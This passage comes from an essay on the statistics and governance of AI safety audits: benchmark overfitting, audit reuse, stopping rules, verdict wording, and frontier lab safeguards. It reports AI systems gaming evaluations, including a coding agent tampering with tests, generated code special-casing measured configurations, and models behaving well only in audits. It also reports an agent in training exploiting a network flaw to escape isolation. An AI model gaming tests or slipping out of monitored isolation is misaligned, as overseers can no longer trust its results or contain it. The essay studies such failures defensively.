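The false promotions did little harm in this experiment. Always promoting the best scorer led to 75 false promotions but the same final improvement as REUSE. The reused set overstated that improvement by less than half a point. REUSE's main benefit was that each accepted change had good evidence behind it.

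REUSE's much larger gain over equal division of the 5% is harder to explain. With eight candidates a round, the formula always requires stronger evidence from REUSE than from equal division after REUSE's first promotion. The advantage presumably came from another part of the set-up, such as using development data to choose a single candidate for testing. REUSE permits this, and it makes REUSE's shares larger. With 10,000 examples, the gap nearly vanished (7.19 points for REUSE and 6.90 for equal division).

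The larger limitation for a safety audit is that REUSE certifies improvement, not an acceptable failure rate. A coding agent whose tampering rate falls from 5% to 4% and then to 3% qualifies for promotion both times, but its rate is still far above a limit of 1%. The guarantee also fails if the developers read the logs of failed runs and fix what they find.

### Panel size and released scores

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, measured how overfitting depends on the size of the audit set and on what the auditor releases. An automated attacker proposed changes to a model that solves grid puzzles, and could request up to 8,000 scores from a fixed panel of 200 cases. The attack succeeded if the apparent improvement exceeded the true improvement by more than 1.64, the most that sampling error could explain under their bound. (The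 units are those of a standard measure of prediction error.)

| What the auditor releases | Gap between apparent and true improvement | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores on the same panel | 3.24 | 20 of 20 |
| Scores on a fresh random subsample each time | 1.37 | 0 of 20 |
| Scores under the Ladder | 0 | 0 of 20 |
| Rounded scores | 0 | 0 of 20 |
| One score in total | 0 | 0 of 20 |

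The attack also failed on larger panels, succeeding in all 20 runs on panels of up to 800 cases and in none on panels of 3,200 or more. These results come from a simplified attack on a single cell of the puzzle grid, and a full-scale version stayed below the threshold. Training directly on a panel was much worse than querying its scores. With 24 cases, performance on the panel improved by 2.39 while performance on new cases fell by 1.50.

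Mittal and Gupta also show that a running total of improvements can grow forever if it leaves out setbacks, because a system can lose and regain the same ability repeatedly. A developer who reports how many failures each repair fixed should therefore subtract the new failures it caused.

### Reporting several scores

The Ladder works because it reveals information only when a version sets a new best score. But many audits report results for several categories, so different versions can be best in different ways. Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this can remove the Ladder's advantage. With a fixed number of categories, the test set needs to grow only with log k, where k is the number of submissions. If the number of categories grows in proportion to log k and users may weight the categories as they like, the test set has to grow with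 √k.

They also attacked four public benchmarks for language models. Their attacker submitted thousands of random rules for deciding which of two models should answer each question, then combined the promising rules by majority vote. When the attacker learned only of new records in the overall score, the combined system took an undeserved first place in 48.5% of trials. The figure was 95.2% when the attacker saw a submission's score on each task, provided no earlier submission had beaten that combination of scores. The combined system never came first on new questions.

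The attack used up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi do not settle how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Still, an audit of the coding agent that reports separate failure counts for ten programming languages gives developers much more information to fit the agent to than a single verdict would.

### Fitting without an attacker

These attacks are deliberate, but a search can also fit its benchmark without being instructed to. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026), three language models wrote programs for graphics processors. In each round, a model revised the best program so far and received detailed feedback on its speed and correctness in a few configurations, such as particular input sizes. The loop kept the revision if it scored higher than the previous best. Gallego then tested each final program in a configuration the search had not measured.

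Of 53 programs that had become at least 5% faster in the measured configurations, 16 (30%) did not keep the gain in a new configuration. One ran eight times as fast as the original in the measured configurations but 10% slower in the new one, because the model had written a fast path for the measured case only. Two others gave wrong answers in the new configuration. Two of the 16 had an innocent explanation, since the original program was already running about as fast as the hardware allowed.

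Three of the task descriptions accidentally mentioned the configuration that Gallego meant to keep secret. Some models wrote a branch specifically for that configuration, and their programs passed the final test. When Gallego removed the information and repeated the search, those branches disappeared. So information about an audit set can leak through its documentation as well as its results.

The voting attack relied on luck, but these programs could read which configuration they were running in and act accordingly, so new cases drawn from the same few configurations would not have exposed the problem. A coding agent could similarly learn to behave well in the kinds of repository that an audit uses, especially if they all look alike.

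### Benchmarks that survived years of reuse

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same benchmarks for years with surprisingly little overfitting. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two widely used collections of labelled images, by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy dropped on the new sets, which they attribute to slightly harder images, but the order of the models stayed almost the same. Each point of accuracy gained on an old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If researchers had merely fitted the old test sets, those gains should have shrunk on the new ones. The earlier *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) also found that the best models increased their lead on new images.

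Competitions offer another check, because the website Kaggle ranks teams publicly during a contest and then on separate data at the end. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reports that Roelofs and colleagues examined more than 100 such contests in 2019 and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports that public and private scores generally move in parallel, though with considerable variance. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes an exception in a contest on Higgs boson data, where a team that admitted to adjusting its parameters to raise its public score fell from first place to eighth in the final ranking.

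More recent experiments had similar results. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models and deliberately used test results to choose settings such as the learning rate, which textbooks forbid. Scores rose, but usually by less than they varied from run to run, and the rankings barely changed. On the image tasks, tuning on the test set gave the same score as tuning on separate data in 41–48% of runs, nearly always because both methods chose the same settings.

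Bertran and colleagues had AI agents develop models for eight tasks, with validation scores as feedback. The scores stayed close to those on held-out data. A new agent given only a 32-token description of the winning strategy, and no access to the validation set, matched the original to within 5% in 38 of 41 comparisons. Such a description is too short to record the quirks of thousands of validation examples, so the gains must have come mostly from good general strategies. Agents that learned only whether each model beat the previous best did as well as agents that saw exact scores.

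### Whether safety audits share these conditions

Several conditions behind these results are missing from a typical safety audit.

The most obvious difference is size. Most of the validation sets in Bertran and colleagues' study had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, while the coding agent's audit has 300. A safety loop also involves far fewer submissions than a long-running benchmark, but this helps only if each audit reveals little.

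How developers use the results matters even more. Choosing a learning rate changes a model's behaviour everywhere, so it is a poor way to fit particular test cases. Training on failed scenarios fits them much more precisely. When Fregonara and colleagues trained models directly on the test data, accuracy reached 98.9–100%. When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents access to individual validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means, 38 of 102 checkpoints did more than 10% better on the validation set than on held-out data. A developer who reads the log of every failed run and repairs what went wrong has the same kind of access, even if they aren't trying to inflate the score.

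Similarity between versions also protects benchmarks. Models for the same task tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand submissions may amount to only a few different ones. If all 20 versions of the coding agent tampered in the same 1% of tasks, the chance of a false pass would stay at 4.9% instead of rising to 64%. Successive versions of one agent are probably alike in most respects, but a repair aimed at the failed scenarios makes them differ in exactly the behavior the audit tests.

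Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder without knowing it. A zero-failure criterion works against this because it turns a fail into a pass when failures drop from two to none, which is weak evidence of improvement. When two versions get different results on only two scenarios, a new version that is no better overall would still beat the old one on both up to a quarter of the time.

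The benchmark studies also mostly concern rankings. In Fregonara and colleagues' summary of the results, the image models kept their order, but their accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet. A buyer choosing between two coding agents could accept such a drop, but a company that claims a tampering rate below 1% could not, because a slightly harder set of tasks might push the rate well above that limit even without overfitting.

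Outsiders often can't tell which conditions applied. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 90 studies of self-improving AI systems and found that only 60% reported testing on tasks that weren't used to choose between versions. Some of the others may have run such a test without reporting it.

Bertran and colleagues' experiment suggests a way to check for overfitting. When their agents had exploited the validation examples, new agents working from a 128-token description could not reproduce the gains. Flagging checkpoints whose gains could not be reproduced caught all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64. A developer could check a repair the same way, by asking a second team to rebuild it from a short description, such as "remove sloppy code from the training data", without access to the audit set. If the second team's agent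 also passes, the repair probably didn't depend on details of those 300 scenarios.

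## Wording the verdict and deciding to stop

The company can't decide whether to stop testing from the audit's 95% bound on the failure rate alone, because the decision also depends on what another round would cost and how much harm a defective agent would do.

### The price of another round

Suppose that 80 of every 100 agents like this one never tamper, and the other 20 tamper in 1% of tasks. After 300 clean scenarios, the chance that the agent is a tamperer falls from 20% to 1.2%. Another 300 would catch a tamperer 95% of the time. Running them is better than releasing the agent now if

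π × D × L > C,

where π is the chance that the agent is defective, D is the detection power of the next round, L is the net loss from releasing a defective agent, and C is the cost of the round, including the delay. This assumes that the round raises no false alarms.

Suppose the round costs $30,000 and the agent would do 10,000 jobs before anyone noticed a problem. A defective agent would then tamper in about 100 of them.

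| Use | Loss per tampered job | Total loss (L) | Expected loss that another round averts | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway prototypes | $200 | $20,000 | $230 | Release |
| Payment software | $100,000 | $10 million | $115,000 | Test again |

The evidence and the 1% bound are the same in both cases. For payment software, a second clean round would lower the chance of a defect to 0.06%. A third would prevent only about $5,700 in expected losses, so the company should stop testing after 600 scenarios.

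Further testing can also be pointless when the agent isn't safe to release. In an earlier example, no matter how many tests the agent passed, the auditor still saw a 14% chance that it behaved well only in audits. More scenarios of the same kind can't catch such an agent, so D is zero. If releasing such an agent would cost $10 million, the expected loss is $1.4 million, and a release makes sense only if a good agent would earn more than about $1.6 million. Otherwise the company should withhold the agent, find a different kind of test, or reduce the possible loss, for example by locking the test files.

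Customers would bear much of that loss. A company that counts only its own share will tend to stop testing too early, which is a reason to give outsiders a say in setting the tolerance.

### When to give up

Wald's test has a boundary at which the auditor rejects the system. A repair loop needs one too, because repeated failures are evidence against the way the company builds its agents as well as against the current version.

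Suppose the company is 70% sure that its training method is sound. If the method is sound, each repair has a 60% chance of ending the tampering. If it is flawed, perhaps because training rewards any job whose tests pass, the chance is 5%. The first repair therefore has a 44% chance of working. After three failed repairs, the company should be only 15% sure of its method, and a fourth repair has a 13% chance of working. Changing the training reward is probably a better use of money at that point. The company should set a limit on failed repairs before the first audit, because people will find it harder to stop once they have put months of work into repairs.

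Repairing and retesting without a limit also makes the eventual pass less informative. Suppose the repairs do nothing and each version faces 300 fresh tasks. An agent that tampers on 1% of tasks then has a 14% chance of passing within three attempts, and is certain to pass eventually if attempts are unlimited. An agent that never tampers always passes, so the likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 20 for a single audit to 7 when three attempts are allowed and 1 when there is no limit.

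*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News) reports that OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which is evidence that its reviews can end in rejection. A pass from OpenAI is therefore more informative than if no result could have stopped a release. But we can't tell from one rejection how often a defective model passes.

### What the verdict should state

An accurate verdict on the coding agent might read:

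> Version 4.2, with its current instructions and tools, tampered in none of 300 tasks randomly sampled from customers' October jobs. An AI judge that had caught 48 of 50 planted cases read every log. We allowed at most three versions, each with a fresh sample, and the first two failed. At 95% confidence, the tampering rate on such jobs is below about 1.4%, which is within the 2% tolerance we had set. This verdict lapses if the model, instructions or tools change, if the mix of jobs shifts, or if anyone confirms a case of tampering.

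The bound is 1.4% instead of 1% because it allows for three attempts and for the judge's misses (assuming the judge's true detection rate is 96%). A customer who read only that the agent had passed 300 tests could not work out the 1.4% bound.

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, build similar discipline into a protocol, which they tried on a simulated system with 24 components. They measured how often their evaluation reported a fault in a component that had none. It made no such error on the 20 components with enough data, so they report a 95% upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate, below the 20% tolerance chosen in advance. Counting each component separately at each of three levels of demand would have given 54 cases and an upper bound of 5.4%, but cases that share a component are unlikely to be independent.

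Zhu and Chang's protocol also allows the evaluator to give no verdict. A system's choices determine which situations it enters, so a test may never reach the situation it was meant to examine. Of 72 combinations of component and demand level, 18 produced too little data, and Zhu and Chang recorded these as abstentions. If the coding agent gave up before reaching the tests in 40 of its 300 scenarios, an auditor following this rule would count only the other 260 and report a bound of 1.15%.

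Zhu and Chang give separate results, rather than a combined pass or fail, for whether the protocol ran correctly, how much it covered, how often it raised false reports, and each hypothesis they tested. But their label for the false-report result, "SAFETY CONFIRMED", is too strong. The bound allows a false report for about one component in seven, and readers need to see that number next to the label.

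### When a verdict lapses

A verdict can become outdated even if the system stays the same. Zhu and Chang ran a drift detector, which raises an alarm when new data look different from a reference set, on 45 batches of fault-free data, and it raised 29 alarms. None came from the 15 batches with the same level of demand as the reference set, so the alarms reflected a change in demand. Their protocol treats such an alarm as a reason to discard the old reference and compute a new one. The experiment confirmed that this step runs as designed, but did not show that it makes an outdated evaluation accurate again.

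In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose the same principle for audits of AI companies. They warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so auditors should state the assumptions behind each finding and automatically withdraw the finding when a key assumption fails. Auditors would periodically reassess slow-changing matters such as safety culture, review major changes such as new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and continuously monitor fast-changing matters such as software settings. A fixed expiry date alone would come too late if an agent got new tools the day after the audit.

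They also define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much an auditor has to take on trust from the company:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess particular systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
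- AAL-3 and AAL-4 go further, and at AAL-4 auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither is feasible yet.

These levels are about deception by the company, not by its model. Auditors with complete access to honest staff could still face a model that behaves well only in tests. A high level doesn't replace a large sample either.

Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, which is another form of retrying.

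OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first outside assessors. The rules cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, dispute resolution and publication. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff from three of the four assessors, also recommend several of these measures. How much independent assurance the assessments provide depends on how much access the assessors get. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

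### What the law asks for

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, leaves most of these choices to the companies. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes an approach in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies can check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. California still has to settle how detailed the companies' documents must be, which will partly determine whether outsiders learn the sample sizes and tolerances behind a verdict.

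In May, OpenAI (2026) responded to California's law and the EU's code of practice with a Frontier Governance Framework covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI applies its assessment process to its released models and, in some cases, to models used internally that might circumvent oversight.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that such rules presuppose evidence that current audits can't provide. For example, legal frameworks increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objective, and the non-identifiability argument applies to any such evidence that comes from behaviour alone. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has a given capability or bound how biased it is.

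They define an "audit gap" for each framework by comparing the level of access that its accepted evidence implicitly assumes with the level that independent auditors can routinely get. They rank access on a five-step scale that runs from behaviour alone, through documents, to a model's internals. Green means the auditors have enough access, amber means special arrangements could close the gap, and red means the necessary access isn't available at scale. Of seven main frameworks, they code SB 53 red and Singapore's partly green and partly amber. The EU AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act, India's guidelines, the Council of Europe's convention and the OECD's recommendation are all amber.

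The colours depend on more judgment than this definition suggests. SB 53 and the EU AI Act have the same access code (behaviour and documents) but different colours. The Council of Europe and OECD texts are amber even though their code is behaviour alone, which auditors can already observe. Seth and Sankarapu appear to judge how hard each framework's most demanding claims are to verify. This is reasonable, but it makes the coding harder to reproduce. They report that the overall result holds under plausible changes to the disputed codes.

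A regulator could reply that SB 53 doesn't demand proof. A company may satisfy it by documenting its practices, and Ziosi describes the law's purpose as generating evidence for later policy. Seth and Sankarapu anticipate this reply by separating what satisfies a law from what an independent auditor can verify, so their warning applies mainly to readers who mistake legal compliance for verification.

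Another reply is that evidence can be useful without being conclusive, as in the earlier example with three objectives. Behavioural tests are "insufficient" to show that a hidden objective is absent, but that word obscures the fact that they can still be useful.

Seth and Sankarapu also say that ruling out a hidden objective requires evidence from inside the model, but they concede that methods for reading a model's internals aren't yet mature enough to provide it. They cite probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive responses with a false-positive rate of 1%. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, more than 90% of the responses such a probe flagged would be honest. In AuditBench, the most successful tools relied on conversation with the model rather than on its internals. Trying internal methods alongside behavioural tests, as Seth and Sankarapu propose, still seems sensible because the two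 may miss different problems.

### Safety cases and staged reviews

A developer can also try to make a system acceptably safe without knowing its objective. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and says structured safety documents should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

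The guidelines include several ways for a run to fail review. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the training team writes a dissent looking for weaknesses in the argument, and the team has to answer it. Each senior reviewer can then veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, and OpenAI must be ready to pause all affected runs if a new finding, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case. That last rule is the kind of expiry condition Brundage and colleagues recommend.

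OpenAI's staged scheme, published in November, requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The last column of the table is an interpretation in terms of the four claims.

| Stage | Main protections | What the safety argument needs to be true of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolation and monitoring | Very little, if the isolation holds and the monitors work |
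| Internal deployment | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | The rate and failure-mode claims for staff work |
| External deployment | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the fact | The same claims for a much wider range of users, including attackers |

OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so the argument depends mostly on the safeguards around the system, which can also fail. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a network flaw to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the job. It now stops such jobs automatically when monitors detect internet access.

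Before internal deployment, OpenAI tests for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays past Codex tasks. The tests for specific failures support the record claim and provide some evidence about failure modes. The replayed tasks support a rate claim for staff work, as far as the simulated tools resemble real ones.

None of these tests establishes the claim about the model's objective, but the later stages depend on that claim to some extent. Staff can give a model access to the internet, internal messages and source code, and customers will use it in ways nobody tested. Expecting it to behave as intended in those situations partly assumes that it has the intended objective. Monitoring reduces the risk, unless the model misbehaves mainly in ways the monitors miss.
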